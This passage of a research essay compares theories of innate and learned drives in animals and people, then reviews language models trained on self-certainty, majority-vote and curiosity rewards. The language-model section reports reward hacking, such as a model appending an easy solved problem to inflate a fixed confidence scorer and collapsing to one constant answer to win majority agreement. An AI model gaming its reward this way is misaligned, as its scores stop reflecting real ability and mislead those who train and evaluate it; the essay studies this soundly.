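The ranking depends on the numbers chosen, but each remedy has a limit that better numbers wouldn't remove. A fixed reward pulls every value towards what its formula measures. If the formula returns 0 for hidden spiders or for another agent's pain, the reward will gradually erase any learned concern about them, the same way it corrects errors. Periodic correction can preserve such concerns, but only if the teacher notices what has changed. Walking in loops is easy to spot in a grid of 25 cells, but an error that appeared only in rare situations would be much harder to spot. An outer test comes after the drift and selects among agents without repairing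 any of them.

Freezing the learned reward function, as in the ISR experiment, avoids the circle because the agent's later values can't change the reward. But freezing also preserves any mistakes the function contained when its training stopped. A more workable compromise would let the learned reward function change only when a trustworthy signal is available, such as a visible spider or a present caregiver. The agent would keep values that the fixed reward can't detect, and could still correct them later. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested only part of this, since the caregiver in their experiment never came back.

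## Whether general drives can account for what animals and people want

Learned values have to start from some fixed reward, but proposals differ on how many fixed rewards a mind needs. People are a natural test case because they want so many different things. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that a few are enough. He derives the human drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and fun from empowerment, with sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of love and empathy as the main exceptions. Steve Byrnes thinks people have many, including separate innate drives for status, play, standing up and perhaps even certain kinds of landscape.

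Byrnes and Cannell have argued at length online about how much of human behaviour the general drives explain, but they agree on more than it first appears. Byrnes once guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell called that reasonable. Cannell accepts that hunger, thirst and pain are innate, but he thinks such drives become inactive once satisfied and do little to train the brain. Byrnes accepts an innate drive for curiosity.

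### Cannell's five-part model

Cannell describes an animal's mind as five connected parts:

- The utility function, U, scores situations. It is the innate reward function, and Cannell thinks it mostly estimates empowerment and the value of new information.
- The world model, W, learns to predict what will happen.
- The planner, P, uses W to imagine courses of action and U to score them.
- The value function, V, learns from the planner and gives quick estimates of long-run utility.
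- The action function, A, picks actions to which V gives a high value.

His example is a young dog and a young cat in his home. In their favourite game, the dog chases the cat and pins it to the floor. Suppose the cat can reach any of four places from the table but can't leave the spot while pinned. Its control over where it goes next is 2 bits on the table and 0 bits when pinned. The planner therefore gives the pinned state a low score, and V learns to give low values to that state and the moments leading up to it. The next time the cat sees the dog across the room, it runs for the centre, partly because it can jump from there to either the table or the couch.

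The planner can change V without new experience, so the cat could learn to avoid a corner where the dog has never trapped it.

Genes can also give V and A useful starting values. Cannell cites newborn rodents' avoidance of birdlike shadows as an example. He thinks such starting knowledge matters less in animals that do more learning. He roughly estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁵ operations during its training and a cat's about 10²¹.

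Byrnes objects that this mixes learning with things that aren't learning. He thinks V and W start out random, and that separate circuits in the brainstem produce most newborn behaviour. He compares them to a firmware module that takes over a robot when its battery is nearly empty and drives it to the charger, which nobody would describe as prior knowledge inside the robot's learning system. The distinction could matter because a starting value in V should fade if experience contradicts it, whereas a separate circuit could go on triggering the same behaviour for life.

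### Three ways a behaviour can arise

Byrnes divides behaviours that increase empowerment into three kinds, according to their origin. Some are innate, such as breathing. People learn others from experience, such as checking the weather forecast before going out. They work out the rest by reasoning or pick them up from their culture, as when someone who has never been to prison tries to avoid it. In Cannell's model, the first kind comes from U and the starting state of V and A, the second from what V and A have learned, and the third from fresh planning with W and P.

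Several kinds of evidence can narrow down where a behaviour comes from. A newborn can't have reasoned its way to it, and an animal can't learn it by trial and error if the benefit arrives years later. A behaviour is more likely to be innate if differences in it between people follow differences in their genes, or if stimulating one spot in the brainstem sets it off.

Cannell rejects the argument from delayed benefits. He says empowerment is a stand-in for distant consequences, so the animal doesn't need to know what its options are for.

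A drive can evolve because it increases empowerment without being a drive for empowerment. Byrnes gives the example of a person who is quick to anger and revenge. Other people learn not to cross such a person, which is a form of power, but hardly anyone gets angry in order to gain power. Fear of heights also preserves options, by preventing falls. Evolution can select for these effects over many generations, like the outer loops that search for reward functions, and leave the animal with a much simpler rule. Showing that a behaviour is empowering is therefore weak evidence about which reward the animal's brain computes.

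### The lock pick and the newborn bat

Byrnes doubts that a baby could compute empowerment. He imagines deciding in the morning whether to carry lock picks, which could get him through a locked door or get him arrested if the police search him. Suppose the picks add 1 bit of control at a locked door, an arrest removes 5 bits, and the extra weight always removes 0.01. In a city with a 10% chance of a locked door and a 1% chance of arrest, he gains 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 bits on average. On a remote mountain with no doors and no police, he loses 0.01. Whether the picks increase his control depends on where he will be in the afternoon, and a baby knows far less about its future than he does.

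Cannell replies that an agent always estimates empowerment relative to what it currently knows, so the estimate never requires omniscience. On this account, a newborn's estimate would concern things like controlling its limbs, moving its head and making sounds. This is a fair answer for an adult with lock picks, who can guess at the odds. It is less convincing for a skill that will be useful only later in life, since the newborn knows nothing that would suggest that use.

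Byrnes says that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans never do, though flapping achieves nothing for either at that age. Cannell thinks one general drive can produce both results because a bat's long arms are suited to flapping and a baby's short arms to flailing. He points to simulated agents that learned to balance poles and even to walk by maximising their options. He also allows that bats may have some innate wiring that inclines them to flap, which concedes much of Byrnes's argument.

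Neither Byrnes nor Cannell offers measurements, and Byrnes admits he hadn't checked whether bats raised away from other bats flap. A simulation could test Cannell's answer by giving a bat's body and a baby's body the same reward. The result might depend heavily on what the reward measures, as it did for the simulated ant that SEE trained. A reward for control over arm positions favours any distinguishable movement, and it's not obvious why it would favour a rhythmic stroke over the others.

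Byrnes and Cannell also fail to agree about walking. Byrnes thinks babies have innate drives to grasp, stand and walk, and mentions the stepping reflex, in which newborns make walking movements long before they can support themselves. Cannell says that people clearly learn to walk, and that they learn slowly. Byrnes then compares two learners with identical bodies. One has only a general reward, and the other also gets a reward for a few movements that suit its body, such as standing. He expects the second to learn faster and more reliably, so evolution should have favoured it. This is a plausible argument for some specific rewards, since simulated agents also learn faster when they get rewards for useful intermediate steps. But it doesn't show how many specific rewards there are, and Cannell can accept a few while still claiming that general drives account for most of what animals and people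 want.

### Why animals play-fight

Play-fighting is a harder case for Cannell. Byrnes argues that it trains young animals for real fights, and that evolution gave them a drive to do it because they couldn't discover the benefit themselves. They play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight.

Cannell's model explains why the cat runs from the dog once the game has started, but not why the cat joins in. By his own account, the cat learned that it nearly always loses when they wrestle, so an agent that wanted only control would stay on the table. Curiosity explains joining in better, because an opponent is hard to predict and there is a lot to learn from one. But a general drive still doesn't easily explain specific features of play, such as the bow dogs use to invite it, people's laughter, and the way animals hold back their claws and teeth. Cannell accepts that this restraint needs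 a separate explanation, perhaps the animal equivalent of empathy.

Rats whose cortex has been removed still play with each other. Byrnes considers this strong evidence for an innate drive, because he locates most of the learning from scratch in the cortex and related structures. Cannell answers that mammals with small brains depend less on the cortex, and that rats have many motor skills from birth, whereas in people the cortex does almost everything. Both points seem right, so the experiment is better evidence about rats than about children. It also doesn't rule out that the rest of the rat's brain computes some crude measure of control.

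### Status, scenery and unwanted options

The sharpest disagreement is about social status, which Cannell thinks children learn to want. In this account, a baby seeks control over the hidden variables that affect its life, and the same general learning signal applies whether the variable is the position of a limb or a belief in a parent's mind. Once the child understands that other people's beliefs determine what it can do, it tries to influence those beliefs, and status is a measure of that influence.

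Byrnes replies that some people care about status much more than others do, and that the difference seems to depend on their genes and hardly at all on the family they grew up in. If people wanted status only because it is useful, he would expect less variation of this kind. Cannell can answer that genes could set the relative weights of curiosity and control, and that a child with a high weight on control would grow up to care more about status. To decide between the two explanations, researchers could test whether people who care most about status also care most about other kinds of control, such as money or mechanical skill, as they should if all of these depend on a single weight. A spot in the brain where stimulation makes people feel high in status would be more direct evidence for Byrnes's view, but he says he knows of none.

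They also disagree about what first makes a baby interested in people. Byrnes believes that curiosity alone could lead a baby to study the colours of pebbles forever, so the baby needs an innate pull towards faces and voices. Cannell notes that speech fills a baby's surroundings, so any good learner will come to model it, and that a drive for control then gives the baby a reason to talk. People respond to a baby in more ways than pebbles do, but under a general measure of control they have no special status, and an elaborate enough toy could compete with them.

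Byrnes and Cannell disagree about why people enjoy a window view. Byrnes suspects that people have innate tastes in scenery, and asks why someone would still enjoy looking at a river after three years at the same window, when there is almost nothing left to learn from it. Cannell thinks the view keeps some information value because the light and weather change, and because it suggests places to explore. But the weather also changes over a car park, so information value alone doesn't explain why people would pay more for a river view.

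A commenter on their exchange gives a simpler counterexample, a button that offers 100 new ways to be tortured, each available at will. Pressing it would add more than 6 bits of empowerment, but nobody would want to. Most people would be tempted by a button that offered 100 new pleasures. Cannell's full model can explain the difference because U also includes pain. But then people want control over outcomes that other drives already make attractive, so the explanation depends on those drives more than the name "empowerment" suggests.

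### Prediction as the only drive

G Gordon Worley III, who also writes about AI alignment, proposes an even shorter list. He sees the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which acts to minimise the error in predicting its own inputs. Low error produces a positive signal and high error a negative one, and he thinks all human values are built on these signals. He finds the theory attractive because control systems are simple, and because it fits his experience in meditation that every sensation comes with a positive, negative or neutral feeling.

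A thermostat shows how this is supposed to work. If it "predicts" 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 degrees. It can remove the error by changing the prediction to 17 or by heating the room to 20. A system that always changed its prediction would never act, so Worley says that evolution fixed some predictions. An animal that can't stop "predicting" enough food will look for food when it has too little.

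One critic objects that a prediction which never updates isn't a prediction in the ordinary sense. Engineers call it a set point, and for an agent it is a goal. Worley largely accepts this and says he is happy to talk about set points instead. The change of terms weakens the theory considerably, because almost any behaviour can be described as reducing the distance to some set point. The theory therefore explains particular values only once it lists the set points, and Cannell and Byrnes were arguing about that list.

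Another critic points out that reinforcement learning researchers have had success with curiosity rewards, which often reward prediction error instead of minimising it. He also warns that any agent looks as though it likes predictability once it knows its surroundings. Someone who eats the same few dishes every week may simply like those dishes. Predicting and wanting also affect planning differently. A person who predicts that a bridge will hold makes plans that rely on it, while a person who wants it to hold thinks about how it might fail. Worley answers that only the brain's low-level control systems minimise prediction error, not the brain as a whole, and that some of these systems influence behaviour more than others. That protects the theory from the objection about curiosity, but it also means the theory makes fewer predictions.

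### Infants, children and the star machines

Experiments with infants provide some of the best support for a general drive for control. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025) reviews several of them. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. In similar experiments, babies kept turning their heads to switch on lights that they barely glanced at. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on what they did, but not when it happened regardless. More recently, researchers found that babies alternate between kicking and lying still, which reduces the movement they see but makes their influence on it clearer. These babies were too young to have reasoned that control is useful, and the lights themselves don't seem to have been the reward.

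Yiu and colleagues then tested whether older children and adults prefer control, variety or both. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot.

- The first always made stars of the same size, whichever slot the star went into.
- The second made small, medium and large stars to match the slot.
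- The third made stars of random sizes.

Only the second machine offers any empowerment. If its three sizes are equally available, choosing a slot gives log₂ 3 bits (about 1.58) of control over the star's size. The other two machines give none, because the size never changes on the first and doesn't depend on the slot on the third.

The participants watched nine examples from each machine. When the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose that slot on the second machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. The participants also applied the pattern to hats and to the brightness of light bulbs.

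The researchers then asked participants which machine they would keep. When the goal was to "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine, while only 20% of children chose the random one. (The paper reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random one, which is impossible alongside the 75%. The accompanying test statistic corresponds to about 7%.) When the goal was to have more things to play with, 59% of adults still chose the second machine, but children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines, with 31% choosing the second.

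In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One let them control size while brightness varied at random, and the other let them control brightness while size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine. For making brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the brightness machine.

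Yiu and colleagues conclude that children use gains in empowerment as a guide when they build causal models. The experiments show that children can tell which features they control and can use that knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that children want control for its own sake. Anyone who has to make a star of a given size should choose the machine that makes it reliably, whatever their drives. Play is a better test of an intrinsic drive, and the children showed no preference for control when they played. Five-year-olds have also had years to learn that control is useful, so the results can't separate an innate drive from a learned one.

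### Fruit flies and zebrafish

Animal experiments can test a drive against brain activity as well as behaviour. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and no other reward. They compared the results with recordings from nine real flies walking on a floating ball in the dark. In the real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts whether the fly will turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

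Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven ready-made actions: walk forward, turn left or right, turn hard left or right, stop, or groom. After training, each agent walked on a virtual ball for nine 30-minute sessions. The researchers then tried to predict each agent's turns from its internal activity, and separately from its recent movement.

Nine of the 20 rewards failed immediately because their agents never turned or turned in only one direction. Of the other 11, only two matched or exceeded the flies on both kinds of prediction: DIAYN, which rewards skills that an observer can tell apart, and Never Give Up, which rewards novelty.

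| | Turns predicted from internal activity | Turns predicted from recent movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 50%. Kutscher and colleagues favour DIAYN because its ratio matches the flies', although Never Give Up comes closer to the flies on both separate scores. Two other results support their choice. Some real flies turn mostly left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's skills varied in much the same way. An untrained version of the agent varied far less, so the variety came from the reward. The trained network also encoded turning and forward speed in a pattern similar to that in the fly's brain.

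DIAYN is related to empowerment, which seems to favour Cannell, but the four versions of empowerment that the researchers tested directly didn't match the flies. Each DIAYN session also used a single skill throughout, so one session corresponds to one fly with a lifelong habit. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may spread different habits across a population so that the flies together explore more of their surroundings. In that case, the objective describes what evolution achieved, and an individual fly need not have a drive to be distinguishable from the others. The designers also built the agents' walking and grooming movements from recordings of real flies, so the best model in the study combines a general reward with a good deal of built-in behaviour.

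The zebrafish study by Keller and his co-workers, which Hadi describes, supports the same conclusion. A device holds a young zebrafish's head still while a moving pattern below it simulates a current. Normally the pattern responds when the fish swims. When the researchers stop the pattern from responding, the fish struggles, gives up for a while, and then tries again. Agents with the standard curiosity rewards, including ICM, disagreement and learning progress, didn't reproduce this. Some swam at full power throughout and others stopped completely.

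With 3M-Progress, the reward that worked, the agent first swims freely in a natural setting and learns a model of how water and movement normally behave. The model is then kept fixed. In the experiment, the agent measures how far its current experience departs from that model, and its reward is the absolute difference between this departure and the recent average departure. If the average is 0.3, a departure of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5 and a departure of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.2, so the agent is rewarded both for leaving familiar conditions and for returning to them. It alternates between swimming and resting, as the fish does.

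The fixed model is much like one of Worley's predictions that never update, except that the agent also gets a reward for moving away from it. ICM's network accounted for about 60% of the variation in the fish's brain activity, even though ICM didn't behave like the fish. Brain activity in this task is simple enough that many models can fit it, so the match in behaviour is the more important result. It suggests that this fish needs something more specific than curiosity, although the specific part could come from early experience as well as from genes.

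### A learned song and a fixed drive

Songbirds are a natural example of a fixed drive with learned content. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. He gets no food for singing well. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues reported in *Science* that dopamine neurons nevertheless respond to how well an adult's song is going. They played a distorting sound over one syllable on some occasions but not others. Dopamine activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose when a distortion could have come but didn't.

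This resembles the TD error in the corridor. If a clear syllable counts as 1, a distorted one as 0, and the bird hears each half the time, he should expect 0.5. A clear syllable then gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one −0.5. In 2025, Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues reported in *Nature* a similar pattern in young birds whose songs were not artificially distorted. Dopamine rose when a syllable came closer to the bird's eventual adult song than his recent attempts had, and fell when it was further away.

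The researchers compared the young birds' syllables with the same birds' later songs, not with their memory of the tutor, which nobody can measure directly. But the tutor's song is the obvious source of the standard, because finches raised without a tutor sing abnormally.

Genes can't contain the song of a particular father, but they can make a young bird memorise what he hears at a certain age and find it rewarding to match the memory. A general drive for control would not be enough to make him copy the song, since a bird that could produce any of eight sounds at will would have 3 bits of control whether or not those sounds resembled his father's song. This supports Byrnes's view that a specific drive is needed, but it also supports Cannell's view that learning supplies most of the detail.

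Cannell himself proposes a similar mechanism for sexual attraction, in which a crude innate detector of human shapes helps the brain find the right learned concept, much as seeing a spider could train a fear of hidden ones. A drive for status could work this way too. Genes might make other people's esteem rewarding, while children learn from the people around them whether hunting, scholarship or money earns it.

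## Language models rewarded by their own predictions

A young finch compares his song with a standard that came from outside him, his memory of his father's song. Since 2025, researchers have trained large language models on rewards that have no such standard. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token, which is also its prediction of how the text will continue.

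Researchers usually use an extrinsic reward to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program compares each one with the known solution and gives correct answers a reward of 1. GRPO, a popular algorithm, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But known solutions are expensive to collect, and some problems don't have any, so researchers have looked for rewards that the model can supply itself.

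### A reward for confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward with the model's "self-certainty". At each token, this measures how far the model's probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance:

self-certainty = average over the answer of KL(U ‖ p)

Here U gives every token the same probability, p is the model's own set of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for information gain. Other methods reward low entropy instead. The two measures usually agree, as an example with a four-token vocabulary shows.

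| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.36 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.99 | 0.24 |

Neither calculation uses the correct token. Intuitor's designers hoped that confidence would correlate with correctness, since language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems.

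Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained on 7,500 maths problems. For each problem the model wrote seven answers, and GRPO made those with above-average self-certainty more likely. A penalty limited how far the model moved from its original behaviour. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training on each reward.

| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) |
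|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correctness | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for self-certainty worked nearly as well in maths as rewarding it for correct answers, and worked better on code, although the model had been trained only on maths. With Qwen2.5-14B, the self-certainty reward raised the MATH500 score from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% for the correctness reward. The larger models collapsed at the start of training under the original settings, so the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers.

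Much of the gain seems to come from learning to present an answer properly. An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but at first it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked format and correctness separately while training Qwen2.5-3B on confidence rewards.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
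|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives 235 as the last total, apparently because it swaps the columns for right and wrong answers in that row. A benchmark that accepts only answers in the right format would show a gain of 28 problems after 20 steps, although the model found two fewer right answers. By step 40, the model found 30 fewer right answers than at the start.

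Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which models use when rechecking their reasoning, became less common. Their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 steps in Qwen3-1.7B. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little from the start, probably because they were already confident and had fewer formatting mistakes to fix. One specialised maths model, Qwen2.5-Math, kept improving throughout.

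Zhao and colleagues report no such decline for self-certainty, even after two passes through the same problems with the same 3B model. The two groups used very similar settings, so something as small as the prompt may affect how long the gains last.

Other confidence rewards failed faster in their tests. Rewarding low entropy led the 1.5B model to print one character over and over, whatever the question. Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer favoured short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. At a probability of 0.9 per token, ten tokens score −1.5 bits and a hundred score −15. Dividing the total by the length favoured long answers instead, because the model could raise its average by adding predictable text.

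### A reward for agreeing with the majority

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a vote instead. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions themselves without the answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each and finds the most common one.
3. Answers with that result earn 1, and all others earn 0.
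4. The training algorithm updates the model, using 32 of the answers.

Suppose six of the model's ten answers are 12, two are 15, one is 9 and one is 20. The six 12s each get a reward of 1 and the other four answers get 0, whether or not 12 is correct. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.82 and each of the other four −1.22. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the model more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15.

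The gains were nevertheless large. The baseline in each case is the same model before training.

| Model | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | AIME 2024 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
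| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 0.8 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the first row shows a rise from about four solved problems to about twelve. On MATH-500, the 7B model did almost as well as one trained on the correct answers to the same test. Format probably contributed to the gain here too. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium ones, a pattern that is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Training cut its average answer to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its score on them to 71.2%. Its score on the hardest problems rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

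Zuo and colleagues also examine how the method can work when the majority vote is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at first, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This is possible because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority still correctly earns 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

This figure overstates the quality of the reward. Suppose all ten answers are wrong, but two agree and the other eight all differ. Those eight get a reward of 0, so eight of the ten rewards are correct. But the matching pair gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, so training reinforces only the wrong answer that the pair shares. When a model gets 13% of its answers right, a reward of 0 for every answer would be correct 87% of the time and teach the model nothing.

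### One answer for every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, gave the same majority reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger training sets and tested it on competition problems outside its training data. At its best, the model did about twice as well as before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers.

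The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 difficult problems. Test scores rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This policy maximizes the reward, because when the model always gives the same answer, all ten samples agree and each earns 1.

The collapse did not occur when the researchers trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model quickly settles on one answer to each question and then has nothing left to learn, because if all ten answers earn 1, the average is also 1 and every advantage is 0. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the model's answers differ, and giving the same answer to every question is one way to make them agree.

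Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could detect with correct answers to 1% of the problems.
- They took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the model agreed with itself most, which delayed the collapse long enough for results comparable to training on correct answers.

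Keeping the reward fixed had the opposite effect in Intuitor. When an unchanging copy of the original model scored confidence, the model being trained learned by about step 100 to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The score rose and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. The difference is probably that a stored label accepts only one result for each question, so no single answer can match them all, while a fixed confidence scorer scores any text, so the model can search for text that scores too high.

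### Does the model learn anything new?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards of both kinds "sharpen" the model's initial distribution, making likely answers more likely without adding new knowledge. The group, which includes some of the researchers behind test-time reinforcement learning, found that scores rose and then fell under every such reward they tried.

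A simplified update rule, which Zhang and colleagues derive for a model that stores a separate probability for every answer, shows how sharpening works:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × advantage)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, η is 1, and the advantage is the reward minus its average. The majority answer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7.

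| Round | Probability of the right answer if it starts at 60% | If it starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

If 70% of the questions are of the first kind, average accuracy rises from 54% to 69%. If only 30% are, it falls from 46% to 31%. The reward is the same in both cases, so the model's starting beliefs determine whether it helps. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also concludes that a model's prior logical ability determines whether such training succeeds.

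Sharpening each question separately can't raise accuracy above the share of questions on which the initial majority answer was right. But Zuo and colleagues exceeded that limit by more than 20 percentage points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, another maths competition, so learning from some questions must have helped the model with others. Learning to finish an answer within the length limit or to use a reliable method more often would help across questions. According to He and colleagues, even training on incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning, and that benefit can't come from the labels.

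The sharpening account is right that the reward contains no outside evidence about which answer is correct. The model may still improve, because it may have learned a method that it uses only some of the time. The account is less convincing about when collapse occurs. He et al. say that the timing depends on the model's initial probabilities and not on engineering choices, but the two groups that trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty started with the same model and got different results.

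Several 2026 papers try to make the vote more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards most of the evidence, since an answer with six votes out of ten gets the same label as one with all ten. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to rule out other answers. These changes can reduce the damage from a weak majority, but not from a mistake that nearly every sample shares.

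Correcting a mistake shared by many of a model's answers requires a check that doesn't depend on those answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, so a wrong answer can lose even if it is the most common. Ordinary text can also provide a check. In a method called RLP, described by He and colleagues, a model reasons before predicting the next token of a document and earns a reward for how much the reasoning improved the prediction. If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next word from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is 1 bit. This reward is closer to the earlier curiosity rewards than a reward for confidence is, because the model is predicting text that someone else wrote.

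### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

Training on correctness also makes models more confident, and they may settle on one approach too early. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, add a bonus for answers that the model finds surprising:

B = −(average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the correctness reward, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and ω shrinks during training. If r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with ω = 1, α = 0.5 and κ = 4, the bonus can be at most 0.25.

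| Answer | B | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct, unfamiliar | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The reward is highest for unfamiliar correct answers and lowest for confident mistakes. The limit keeps a wrong answer from getting a positive reward just because it is unfamiliar.

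Qwen3-4B-Base, trained this way on the DAPO problems, averaged 50.6% on four maths tests, compared with 48.2% when rewarded for correctness alone. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, less than one extra problem out of 30. When ω stayed constant instead of decreasing, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. A strong bonus removed abruptly worked better than one that faded gradually.

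The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which is a useful signal. When the model was rewarded only for correctness, this difference was present at first but disappeared during training.

Dai and colleagues tested a second bonus based on disagreement among an ensemble of value functions instead of world models. With 16 value functions, the average was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for an ordinary actor-critic method. They had also tried counting how often each kind of answer occurred, but most answers fell into the same few categories, so the counts were of little use.

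Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus B is the negative of a confidence reward used by Zhang and colleagues, the average log-probability of an answer. Both rewards can help because they correct opposite faults. An untrained model often spreads its probability over badly formatted answers, and a confidence reward reduces that spread. A model trained on correctness tends to lose variety in its answers, and the surprise bonus slows that loss.

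Neither confidence nor surprise is safe as a language model's only reward for long. The most confident model repeats itself, much like an agent that avoids surprise by facing a blank wall. A model rewarded only for surprise could write random tokens forever, like an agent watching a screen of coin flips that it generates itself. Its surprise measures how unlikely its own words were, so it can find an unfamiliar answer without learning anything about the world.

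### Models that choose their own exercises

In all these experiments, researchers chose the questions. A model that chooses its own tasks comes closer to setting its own goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a language-model agent that selects goals by learning progress. A goal stated in words can have thousands of variants, and the agent can't practise each one to measure its progress, so MAGELLAN predicts progress from the meaning of the goal. If the agent is getting better at growing carrots, for example, it can expect to improve at growing potatoes too. The agent mastered every goal in a large set supplied by people, whereas earlier methods struggled with so many goals or needed experts to group them.

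In self-play, a model can also invent the tasks. One copy, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. In most of the versions that He and colleagues describe, the solver earns the majority reward.

| System | How it chooses problems |
|---|---|
| R-Zero (2025) | Rewards the proposer most when the solver is about 50% confident, and penalises repetition |
| SQLM (2025) | Rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard |
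| SeRL (2025) | Filters the problems, with no reward for the proposer |
| CPMobius (2026) | Rewards a "coach" for changes in the solver's performance |

The last of these is a form of learning progress. Whether it avoids the coin-screen problem depends on how the designer measures performance. Suppose the proposer asks whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and the solver's answers split evenly. A reward for 50% confidence is then at its maximum. The majority reward trains the solver to give the same answer every time, so agreement rises from about 50% to 100%. A coach that measured performance by agreement would be rewarded for this rise, even though the solver is no better at predicting the coin.

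Flipping the coin would show that the solver was still right only half the time. Absolute Zero (2025) has a check of this kind for programming. According to Shafayat and colleagues, its model writes and solves its own coding problems, and a separate program runs the code to validate the solutions, so the model can choose what to practise without judging its own success.

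## Whether an agent with these goals would be safe

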